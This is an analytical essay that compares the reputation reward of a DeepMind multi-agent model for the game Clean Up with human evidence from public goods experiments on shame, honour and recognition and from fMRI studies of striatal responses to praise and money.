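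The main result also applies to a narrower group than the researchers planned to test. In the preregistration, which has the same title, Riener, Schildberg-Hörisch and Werner (2018) predicted that participants who took the easy quiz first would lie more than those who took the hard one first. They also planned to account for each person's first rank, but they listed concern for one's image only among the variables to control for or combine with the treatment. The difference between people who did and did not care about their image is therefore less secure than the result for small changes in rank.

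#### From intelligence to generosity

This experiment is limited evidence about the reputation reward because participants compared their rank with their own earlier rank, the reputation at stake was for intelligence, and participants responded by lying instead of by helping anyone.

Reputations for ability and for generosity can have different effects. In *Multiple Reputations*, de La Trobe, Brown and Walasek (2024) told participants how helpful and competent a stranger was before an investment game. Participants relied on whichever trait mattered more to their returns. Being good on the irrelevant trait did not make up for a bad reputation on the relevant one, although participants still preferred partners with both. Someone might therefore be very sensitive about appearing stupid but not about appearing stingy.

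In Clean Up, an aversion to losing reputation would also produce different behaviour from an aversion to having a lower reputation than one's peers. Even after a long turn at the river, a player's bar shrinks within seconds of her leaving. If she hated any fall in reputation, she would be reluctant to leave, even when far ahead of the group. Under the reputation reward, being far ahead gives her a small incentive to leave, and her falling bar does not bother her until it drops below the average.

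### Naming the least and the most generous

Some public goods experiments are much closer to the reputation reward because they single out people who give less or more than their peers. In *Shame and honour drive cooperation* (Jacquet, Hauert and colleagues, 2011), 180 first-year students in Vancouver played in groups of six classmates. Each received 12 Canadian dollars and decided in each of 12 rounds whether to give a dollar to the group. They played under false names, but in some groups the researchers announced beforehand that after round 10, the two least generous players would have to stand up and write their names under "I donated least". In others, the two most generous players would do the same under "I donated most".

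Both announcements increased giving. Groups gave an average of $33.80 over the first ten rounds under the threat of shame, $32.60 with the prospect of honour, and $22.10 when everyone remained anonymous. The researchers had expected shame to work better than honour, but the difference between the two was not significant.

The experiment had only ten groups of each kind, too few to show that shame and honour are equally strong. The standard deviations that Jacquet and colleagues report imply a 95 percent confidence interval for the difference of roughly −$9 to +$11.50, which includes differences as large as the whole effect of honour. The least generous players did not give significantly more under the threat of shame than under the prospect of honour ($3.00 against $2.40), although an aversion to falling behind should affect them most.

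*Recognizing Contributors* (Samek and Sheremeta, 2014) found a clear asymmetry. In the experiment, 160 Purdue University students played 20 rounds in fixed groups of five. Each player received 80 tokens per round, and every token put into a shared pot returned 0.4 tokens to each member of the group. All players saw their group's contributions ranked, but the treatments differed in whose names and photographs appeared beside them.

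| Players identified | Gave at least 75% in round 1 | Gave at most 25% in round 1 | Average gift in last five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 30% of players | 35% of players | 15% of tokens |
| Everybody | 52.5% | 10% | 34% |
| Top two | 30% | More than 35% | 17% |
| Bottom two | 42.5% | 17.5% | 29% |

Naming only the bottom two contributors raised contributions about as much as naming everybody, while naming only the top two had no significant effect. Much of the difference was already there in the first round, before anyone had appeared on the screen, so players must have responded to the prospect of exposure. Samek and Sheremeta suggest that people are loss averse about their social image and compare themselves with the middle contributor. This is close to the assumption behind the reputation reward.

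The design also helps with the problem that shame can reveal more about a person than honour does. Both selective treatments named two people out of five. If generosity is spread evenly around the middle, being named at the top raises a person's image about as much as being named at the bottom lowers it. Under Bénabou and Tirole's model, the two treatments should then have similar effects. The difference between them therefore suggests that people minded a poor image more than they enjoyed a good one.

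The two experiments differ in ways that could explain why honour worked only in Vancouver. The Vancouver students were classmates who expected to meet again, so honour may have mattered more to them. They also earned it only once, for their total over ten rounds, with two rounds left. At Purdue, the top contributors appeared on the screen after every round, and their groupmates could keep profiting from their generosity for the rest of the game.

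Field evidence is also divided. Samek and Sheremeta cite two field experiments in which publicising people's failure to vote, or reminding them of it, raised turnout more than doing the same for people who had voted. But *Selective Recognition*, a field experiment on charitable giving, found that naming only the highest donors and naming only the lowest donors worked best. It argues that selective naming turns giving into a tournament, in which the top donors win prestige and the bottom donors are shamed. If so, people may compete to lead when leading earns them prestige.

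### What people would pay for recognition

How much people contribute depends on both their desire for a good image and the cost of giving, so a weak response to honour does not prove that people dislike it. *Measuring the Welfare Effects of Shame and Pride* (Butera, Metcalfe and colleagues, 2022) measured the value of recognition in money. In some of the experiments, participants earned points for a charity by working on a task. Before starting, they answered 18 questions about how much they would pay to have their score revealed to other participants, or to keep it hidden, if it fell within a given range. A random mechanism gave them a reason to answer honestly.

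Fries (2023), in *Replication Report*, reproduced the results and found two minor coding errors that did not change the conclusions. The report lists the curves that best fit the answers from an online sample, from students at Berkeley and from a class at Boston University. One can use these curves to calculate how the value of recognition changes if a participant scores 400 points below or above 900, a fairly typical score.

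| Sample | Loss from scoring 500 | Gain from scoring 1,300 | Loss divided by gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online | $0.42 | $0.30 | 1.39 |
| Berkeley | $1.29 | $1.16 | 1.11 |
| Boston University | $1.36 | $1.44 | 0.95 |

A low score therefore mattered more than a high one in the online sample, but the two mattered about equally in the other samples. Only the online curve bent significantly. By comparison, the reputation reward gives a shortfall about 15 times as much weight as an excess, and an excess lowers the reward instead of raising it.

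These curves are smooth, so they could hide a sharp bend at the average. They also relate the value of recognition to a person's own score, and participants had to guess how that score would compare with other people's. But the average value of recognition kept rising over the whole range, up to 1,700 points, in all three samples. If people had disliked being ahead, it should have peaked at a middling score. Butera and colleagues likewise conclude that high performers gain significantly from recognition while low performers lose.

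Some people may still prefer not to stand out, even if the average doesn't show it. Fries fitted a separate curve for each participant and found substantial differences in shape. One of his categories, "hump-shaped", is for people who value recognition most at an intermediate score. These people most resemble agents that are penalized both for falling behind and for getting ahead.

### Why would anyone dislike being ahead?

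In their 2025 paper on the DeepMind model, Hughes, Zhu and colleagues interpret the getting-ahead penalty as a dislike of peers who free ride on one's work. The same term could also represent conformity (a wish to do what others do) or fear that less generous people will resent the leader. These motives lead to different behaviour in someone who has been giving more than her group:

| Situation | Dislike of being exploited | Conformity | Fear of resentment |
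|---|---|---|---|
| The others cannot tell who gave the most | Gives less | Gives less | No reason to change |
| The others gave little because they had little | No reason to change | Gives less | May give less |
| The others gain nothing from her gifts | No reason to change | Gives less | May give less |

A person can have more than one of these motives, and most experiments do not separate them. Conditional cooperation, the tendency to give more when others do, is a common source of confusion. In *Are people conditionally cooperative?* (2001), Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr asked students how much they would give for each possible average contribution by their groupmates. About half gave more as the others gave more, but tended to give slightly less than the others did. About 30 percent gave nothing regardless. A control group in *The Role of the Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* had similar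 shares, with 53.6 percent conditional cooperators and 21.4 percent free riders.

Conditional cooperation fits the reputation reward but provides no evidence that the getting-ahead penalty is above zero. Conditional cooperators stop at or below the average, as they would if they disliked getting ahead, but they could also be stopping to save money. In the standard four-player game, each extra token contributed costs the giver 0.6 tokens, so a player with a large enough falling-behind penalty and no getting-ahead penalty would also contribute the average and then stop. Fischbacher and colleagues' participants were also anonymous, so they did not need to care about their reputation to behave this way.

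#### Leaders who cut back

The best evidence on the getting-ahead penalty in these experiments is how much Samek and Sheremeta's players contributed after seeing their rank. The table shows the estimated change in a player's next contribution, out of 80 tokens, adjusted for what the player gave before.

| Players identified | After giving more than the middle player | After giving less than the middle player |
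|---|---|---|
| Top two | −17.9 | +5.3 |
| Bottom two | −9.7 | +13.7 |

High and low contributors both moved towards the middle, as expected from the reputation reward. Top contributors cut back almost twice as much when the screen showed who they were as when it showed who the bottom two were. Samek and Sheremeta suggest that these top contributors did not want to look like "suckers".

This is more specific than a dislike of being exploited. Top contributors knew in every treatment that others had given less, so that dislike alone would not explain why being identified made a difference. No one could punish them within the game, either. They may have worried about looking foolish, which is a concern about a reputation for shrewdness rather than generosity.

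The estimates do not isolate a dislike of being ahead. Giving less saves money, so a purely financial motive would make people quicker to reduce their gifts than to increase them. Samek and Sheremeta also analysed each treatment separately and did not report testing whether the reactions differed between them.

People may also cut back because they are learning how the game works. A player who gave more than the others can see that she would have earned more by giving less. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* (Burton-Chellew and Guérin, 2022) separated information about what groupmates did from information about participants' own earnings. It concluded that learning to earn more explains the usual decline in contributions better than disappointment with free riders does.

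#### Exploitation

Other experiments better support the idea that people react against free riders. In *Effects of co-players' identity and reputation in the public goods game* (Sampaio, Freitas and colleagues, 2023), 759 participants played with pre-programmed co-players, and some participants learned how cooperative these co-players had been before. Participants gave less alongside known free riders and more alongside known cooperators. This could reflect a dislike of being exploited, but it could also reflect conformity, since participants may have been following their co-players' example.

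Punishment separates the two better, because a conformist has no need to spend money on it. In *The efficient interaction of indirect reciprocity and costly punishment* (2006), Rockenbach and Milinski combined a public goods game with opportunities to punish others and to refuse help to people with bad reputations. Refusing help was cheaper, but players still punished, though less often. They concentrated punishment on free riders and punished them more severely than when punishment was the only option.

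People who feel exploited often act against particular individuals, but the getting-ahead penalty gives an agent no such target. It gives the agent an incentive to clean less, which also hurts the other agents who have been cleaning, and it does not reward the agent for fining the free rider. Even if the penalty represents a real grievance, it captures only part of how people respond to that grievance.

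Butera and colleagues' results also fit this interpretation. Their participants worked for a charity, so low scorers did not profit from high scorers' efforts, and high scorers valued recognition. In Samek and Sheremeta's game, where low contributors did profit from others' contributions, top contributors reduced theirs. But the experiments differed in many other ways, and nobody has shown that free riding explains the different results.

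#### Resentment

Generous people have some reason to fear resentment. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same public goods game in 16 cities and let players pay to reduce one another's earnings. In every city, some people punished group members who had contributed at least as much as they did. This was rare in some places, but in others people punished generous members almost as much as free riders, and punishment did little to raise contributions.

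Part of this punishment may have been revenge by free riders who suspected that generous players had punished them earlier. Pleasant and Barclay (2018) tested another motive in *Why Hate the Good Guy?*. Players who knew that an observer would later choose one of their group as a partner for a trust game punished generous members more than did players who expected no such choice. A stingy player who cannot or will not match a generous rival can still compete by making the rival less generous.

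People sometimes hide a lead even when doing so brings no financial gain. Petrishcheva and colleagues cite an experiment by McManus and Rao in which people were more likely to present themselves as having low ability when their peers were watching. They also cite Bursztyn and colleagues, who found that students were less likely to sign up for an exam preparation course if classmates would know. These students seem to have feared looking too eager, which is close to a penalty for getting ahead. However, Petrishcheva and colleagues found no sign of such modesty among their participants, and all three studies concerned ability or schoolwork, where doing well doesn't directly help anyone else.

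### Leading when others are choosing partners

Competitive altruism predicts that a lead in generosity should bring benefits, so the getting-ahead penalty seems to contradict the theory behind the model. The two are compatible if leading has costs as well as benefits. Let $b$ be what a person expects to gain from partners by moving one unit further ahead, and let $h$ be the harm from exploitation, resentment or looking foolish. Apart from the cost of giving, the value of extending the lead is

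$$b - h$$

Competitive altruism emphasises $b$, while the getting-ahead penalty corresponds to a larger $h$. In Clean Up, players never choose partners, so $b$ may be close to zero within the game. Groupmates can eat the apples that a leader's cleaning produces and fine her, so a small negative value is plausible.

This defence makes the penalty depend on the situation. If an observer were about to choose the best cleaner for a well-paid task, $b$ should rise, and the penalty might turn into a bonus. The DeepMind agents have a fixed penalty, so they could not adjust in this way unless their reward were changed. Even in people, the effect of partner choice is uncertain. The prospect of it had only modest effects on giving in Barclay's trust experiment and in Batistoni and colleagues' online experiment, and Pleasant and Barclay's results suggest that it increases $h$ as well as $b$.

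The standard that people dislike falling behind may also depend on the situation, and it need not be the group average. When an observer will choose one partner from a group, a player who is well above the average but second to one rival still loses, so her reputation deficit is her distance from that rival. The standard was different in the experiments that named the bottom two players, because anyone who ranked above them was safe.

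A public goods game in which players lose nothing by giving would test the getting-ahead penalty more directly. With four players and a multiplier of 4, each token a player contributes returns a full token to her. A player who only wanted to avoid falling behind would have no reason to give less than the average and nothing to lose by giving more. A player who wanted to lead, or to help the group, would give everything. A player with a getting-ahead penalty would hold back, giving about as much as she expected the others to give. If people held back only when their contributions were public, the likely reason would be fear of resentment or of looking foolish. If they also held back in private, conformity or a dislike of giving more than free riders would be more likely explanations.

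## Evidence from neuroscience

Hughes and colleagues cite brain research for two parts of their model, the idea that satisfaction from social life can act as a reward alongside money or food and the claim that a motive for reputation can operate within minutes. The 2025 paper keeps these citations from the 2021 version but makes weaker claims about the brain.

The experiments used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen as an indirect measure of nerve cell activity. A scan divides the brain into voxels, cubes a few millimetres across that each contain many cells. Most of the results concern the striatum, a group of structures deep in the brain that respond to food, drink and money. It includes the caudate nucleus, the putamen and, at the bottom, the ventral striatum, which contains the nucleus accumbens.

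### Praise, money and reliable partners

Izuma, Saito and Sadato (2008), in *Processing of social and monetary rewards in the human striatum*, scanned 19 people on two days. Wake and Izuma later reanalysed the data and described the procedure in *A common neural code for social and monetary rewards*. On the first day, participants picked cards for prizes of 0, 30 or 60 yen, but the researchers had secretly fixed the winnings in each block. Participants then answered personality questionnaires and introduced themselves to a video camera, believing that other people would judge them. On the second day, they saw their own photograph with words that supposedly gave those people's impressions. The researchers had chosen the words so that some blocks contained high praise, some mild praise and some none.

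Money and praise both activated the striatum, especially the left caudate and left putamen. Participants also saw impressions of other people, so the researchers could check whether positive words are pleasant to read no matter whom they describe.

Phan, Sripada and colleagues (2010), in *Reputation for reciprocity engages the brain reward center*, studied how people respond to a partner's reputation. Wardle, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2013), in *The Caudate Signals Bad Reputation during Trust Decisions*, analysed 29 people from the same experiment and described the game they played. In each round, a participant received 20 units and could split them equally with a partner or invest them. An investment doubled to 40, and the partner then returned 20 or nothing. One partner returned 20 units 75 percent of the time, another 50 percent and another 25 percent.

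When a partner returned the money, the ventral striatum responded selectively to partners who had consistently returned it before. Surprise at the money cannot explain this, because it should have produced a larger response to the unreliable partner. A return of 20 was 15 more than that partner's average of 5, but only 5 more than the reliable partner's average of 15. Something about dealing with a trustworthy partner seems to have added to the money's value. But participants believed they were playing against recorded decisions, so they had no reputation of their own to gain or lose.

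*For Love or Money* (Saxe and Haushofer, 2008) is a two-page commentary on the praise experiment and on a study by Zink and colleagues in the same journal issue. It describes a common signal of reward in the striatum for money, praise and status. This is the "common currency" idea that the brain converts different rewards to one scale to compare them. Hughes and colleagues cite the commentary and two other works for the claim about minutes, and the support comes mainly from the other two.

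The praise experiment provides little evidence about speed, because participants learned on a later day how others had judged them. The trust game is more relevant, because participants treated the three partners differently by their sixth encounter with each, about five minutes into the game if the gaps between rounds averaged 6 seconds. People can therefore learn others' reputations as fast as the model requires, but neither experiment tracked a person's own reputation as it rose and fell over a few minutes.

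### Giving in front of strangers

A later experiment studied reputation for generosity more directly. In *Processing of the Incentive for Social Approval in the Ventral Striatum*, Izuma, Saito and Sadato (2009) asked people in a scanner to choose, for each of 78 charities, between donating 500 yen (about 5 US dollars) and keeping it. They made each choice twice, once while two strangers seemed to be watching by video and once while the screen showed empty chairs. The strangers were actors, recorded with neutral faces. At the end, the researchers picked one decision at random and carried it out.

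The 23 people in the analysis gave an average of 33.3 times when observed and 31.3 times when not. The increase was clear only for charities that they considered moderately important. Of 22 people asked afterwards, 21 said that the observers had not influenced them.

Before people decided to give, the left ventral striatum was more active when observers were present. The money at stake was the same, so the researchers attribute the difference to expected approval. Activity was also high when people were about to keep the money with nobody watching. It tended to be lower when they kept the money in public, but the difference was not significant.

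The researchers' choice of voxels weakens this result. They searched for the predicted pattern in striatal voxels that were significantly active both before public giving and before private keeping. They expected high activity in these two conditions, so this selection made the pattern more likely to appear by chance. A second cluster in the ventral striatum, outside the selected area, showed the same pattern, but only at a threshold uncorrected for the number of voxels searched.

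*The drive for a good reputation activates the brain's reward system*, a conference abstract also by Izuma and colleagues, used a task without donations. People disclosed how they tended to behave with respect to social norms, and the presence of observers raised activity in the dorsal (upper) striatum and the medial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. An audience may therefore affect these regions even when people aren't donating money.

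### From an active region to a reward

The case for treating reputation as an intrinsic reward has this form:

1. A good reputation activates the striatum.
2. Rewards activate the striatum.
3. A good reputation is therefore rewarding in itself.

The conclusion does not follow, because things other than rewards may activate the striatum too. Neuroscientists call this step from an active region to a mental state reverse inference. How far it can be trusted depends on how selective the region is. If $A$ stands for activity in the striatum and $R$ for an experience of reward, Bayes' rule gives

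$$\frac{P(R \mid A)}{P(\text{not } R \mid A)} = \frac{P(A \mid R)}{P(A \mid \text{not } R)} \times \frac{P(R)}{P(\text{not } R)}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the striatum is active in 80 percent of tasks that people find rewarding and 40 percent of tasks that they don't. Someone who initially saw even odds that reputation is rewarding should raise that probability to 67 percent after seeing striatal activity in a reputation task. If the striatum were active in 70 percent of unrewarding tasks, the probability would rise only to 53 percent.

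Wardle and colleagues found that, while participants were deciding whether to invest, the caudate was more active for the two less reliable partners than for the reliable one. Participants whose left caudate responded more to the 50 percent partner, relative to the reliable one, also invested relatively less in that partner ($r = -0.48$). Wardle and colleagues interpret the activity as a signal of a bad or risky partner. Inferring reward from caudate activity, as is done for praise, would imply that these partners were rewarding, although participants avoided them.

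In the praise experiment, activity in the left caudate rose with the amount of praise, as it did with the amount of money. *The role of the striatum in social behavior*, a 2013 review, reports that a good reputation did not raise striatal activity in people with a diagnosis of autism, and suggests that they are less sensitive to social rewards. In another experiment, *Nucleus accumbens response to gains in reputation for the self*, people whose nucleus accumbens responded more to praise of themselves than to praise of others used social media more. These links to the size of the reward and to behaviour make it more likely that the activity reflects reward, though the review also lists giving to charity and watching somebody else succeed among the experiences that activate the striatum.

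#### Do praise and money use the same cells?

Activity in the same brain region does not prove that the brain values praise and money in the same way, even if both are rewarding. Ruff and Fehr explain in *The neurobiology of rewards and values in social decision making* that the same cells may assign value to social and non-social things, or separate cells, possibly side by side, may specialise in social ones. fMRI cannot directly distinguish these possibilities because each voxel covers many cells.

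Wake and Izuma therefore compared patterns across voxels in the data from the 19 original participants. If the same cells respond to praise and to money, the voxels that respond most to one should tend to respond most to the other. The correlation was significant but only 0.069 in the left caudate, and it was not significant in the left putamen. A computer program trained to recognise winnings from activity in the left caudate could also tell high praise from none 59.9 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. When the program was trained on praise and tested on money, its accuracy was 55.3 percent.

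Noise in the scans lowers such figures, but Wake and Izuma conclude that only a small subset of cells probably responds to both rewards. They cite single-cell recordings in rats and monkeys, in which 0 to 15 percent of the cells studied responded to two different kinds of reward. The patterns of activity therefore give some support to the idea of a common currency, but most of the overlap in the original scans may come from different cells in the same region.

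Later experiments on social reward agree only in part about which regions respond:

| Experiment | Result |
|---|---|
| *A Common Neural Account for Social and Nonsocial Decisions* (2022) | Shared reward areas, but social decisions used more posterior parts of the medial prefrontal cortex |
| *Your smile won't affect me* (2023) | The ventral striatum responded to the prospect of a social reward but not of a monetary one |
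| *Blunted ventral striatal reactivity to social reward* (2024) | The ventral striatum responded to both social and monetary incentives |
| *Neural Correlates of Reward Processing* (2025) | The prospect of any reward activated the dorsal striatum, but receiving one mainly activated areas at the back of the brain |

The 2023 result covered only two voxels on the right and three on the left, and the experiment used a picture of a happy face as the social reward. People can enjoy seeing a smile without learning anything about their reputation, so such experiments can support social reward in general but not a specific motive to be seen as generous. *Neural mechanisms underlying reward processing and social cognition*, a 2025 replication in Japan, confirmed that activity in the ventral striatum rises with the amount of money people expect. This finding supports the argument's second premise but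 not its first.

### A reward in itself, or a sign of rewards to come?

Even if the brain treats praise like money, showing that people value praise in itself would take separate evidence. Money activates the striatum even though, as *Being right, but losing money* notes in passing, people value it because of what they have learned it can buy. Praise may also owe its value to experience, for example because well-liked people get more help.

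Reinforcement learning makes the problem more precise. Rilling, Sanfey and colleagues (2004), in *Opposing BOLD responses to reciprocated and unreciprocated altruism in putative reward pathways*, started from the theory that dopamine cells in the midbrain signal errors in predicted reward. In its standard form, the error is

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

where $r$ is the reward received now, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $V(s)$ and $V(s')$ are the future rewards that a person expects before and after an event. Suppose Ana has no intrinsic concern for reputation but has learned that praise leads to better partnerships. Praise raises her expected future reward from 10 to 12. With a discount factor of 0.99, the error is

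$$0 + 0.99 \times 12 - 10 = 1.88$$

Ben enjoys praise for its own sake. He receives an intrinsic reward of 1.98 and his expected future reward stays at 10, so his prediction error is also $1.98 + 0.99 \times 10 - 10 = 1.88$. Even a perfect measurement of this signal could not distinguish the two people at that moment. The DeepMind agents also estimate future reward separately from the reward they receive, so a response in the striatum could correspond to either quantity.

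The donation experiment does not rule out Ana's motive. To make the encounter more meaningful, the researchers told participants that they would do other tasks with the two observers after the scan. Participants could therefore have thought that making a good impression would be useful, even though the observers were not really there.

Experiments give mixed evidence on whether the ventral striatum's response to trust and cooperation depends on future benefits. *Norms and the Flexibility of Moral Action* describes a meta-analysis by Bellucci and colleagues, which found that decisions to trust tend to engage the ventral striatum in repeated games but not in one-shot games. This suggests that the response depends on the chance that a partner will reciprocate later. But Rilling and colleagues found responses in 19 people who played one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. After a participant cooperated,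 activity in the ventral striatum rose if the partner had also cooperated and fell if the partner had not. This was a response to the outcome rather than to the decision, and money alone could account for the difference, because mutual cooperation pays more than being exploited.

An experiment could try to distinguish Ana from Ben by letting people learn over many rounds that praise in the task never brings any other benefit. Ana's response should then fade, while Ben's should remain. But people have learned over a lifetime that praise is useful, and unlearning this might take much longer than an hour in a scanner.

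### Rewards in the scanner, penalties in the formula

The reputation reward is never positive, so it omits the pleasure of approval. Praise could relieve someone whose reputation is lower than the group's, but further praise would be slightly unpleasant once that person had caught up.

Activity in the left caudate, by contrast, rose from no praise to mild praise and again to high praise. This result conflicts with the getting-ahead penalty if the activity reflects reward and if high praise made people feel ahead of their peers. Both assumptions are uncertain. The praise was about personality in general, and people may not have compared it with what others received. In the behavioural experiments on recognition, people also valued higher scores more on average.

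The donation experiment does not show whether people gave to win approval or to avoid disapproval, as Izuma and colleagues acknowledge. They slightly favour approval because Knutson and colleagues had found that ventral striatal activity increased with expected gains of money but did not respond to the prospect of avoiding a loss. But they also cite an experiment by Tom and colleagues in which striatal activity fell as potential losses grew. The lack of a significant drop in striatal activity when people kept the money in public therefore neither establishes nor rules out a penalty for looking selfish.

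*Neural Correlates of Gender Differences in Reputation Building* included negative judgments. In the experiment, 16 people played a trust game with computer programs as the investors and decided how much to return. Women reacted more strongly than men to negative judgments of their reputation, but a comparison of eight women with eight men is too small to rely on. This experiment is more relevant to a reputation for generosity than the praise experiment, because participants could return nothing, match the original transfer or equalise the payoffs. However, having one's conduct judged negatively is different from having a lower reputation than one's peers.

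The nearest parallel to the getting-ahead penalty is the fall in activity that Rilling and colleagues saw when a partner did not return cooperation. The participant had been more generous than the partner and had gained less. The fall could reflect a dislike of being exploited, but it could equally reflect a dislike of losing money or of earning less than someone else.

Wake and Izuma found possible evidence that people care about their relative reputation. In all four parts of the striatum they examined, the pattern of activity when participants received high praise resembled the pattern when they saw other people receive only mild praise. They speculate that a rival's poor reputation is pleasant because it raises one's own standing. Under the reputation reward, an agent with a below-average reputation likewise benefits when the group average falls. However, the comparison of activity patterns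 was exploratory, and the pattern for mild praise of others was consistent between scans in only two of the four areas.

Hughes and colleagues cite brain experiments for the timescale of reputation, but people in those experiments never learned that they had given less than their peers. The experiments therefore provide no estimate of either penalty or of the 15-to-1 ratio between them.

### Reputation or relative earnings?

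The striatum also responds to differences in pay between people. In *Social comparison affects reward-related brain activity in the human ventral striatum*, Fliessbach and colleagues (2007) put pairs of people in adjacent scanners and paid them for correct answers in an estimation task. Changing one person's payment affected the response in the other person's ventral striatum. The task did not involve generosity.

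Inequity aversion requires some sensitivity of this kind, but so does wanting to earn more than other people. Ventral striatum activity alone therefore cannot show whether a person playing Clean Up is thinking about who cleaned or who ate.

The donation experiment separates the motives better, because the presence of observers changed brain activity before a gift without changing anyone's payoffs. Neither inequity aversion alone nor the reputation reward, which does not depend on who is watching, predicts this change. The result is better evidence for a wish to be seen as generous.

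A scanning experiment could test the formula by separating contributions from earnings in a public goods game. After each round, the experimenter would show a player the group's average contribution and everyone's earnings, including random bonuses and deductions. With contributions measured in tokens and the average DeepMind weights, the predictions would be:

| What the player learns | Reputation reward | Inequity aversion |
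|---|---|---|
| She gave 5 tokens less than average, but a deduction leaves everyone with equal earnings | −13.5 | No penalty |
| She gave the average, but a bonus puts her ahead in earnings | No penalty | Guilt |
| She gave 5 tokens more than average, but a bonus leaves everyone with equal earnings | −0.9 | No penalty |

The experimenter would still have to decide which brain activity counts as a penalty. One approach could be to find the pattern that appears when a player loses money, then look for it when the same player learns that she has given too little. If this response reflects an aversion to falling behind, players who show it most strongly should also increase their contributions most in the next round, even when their earnings already match everyone else's.
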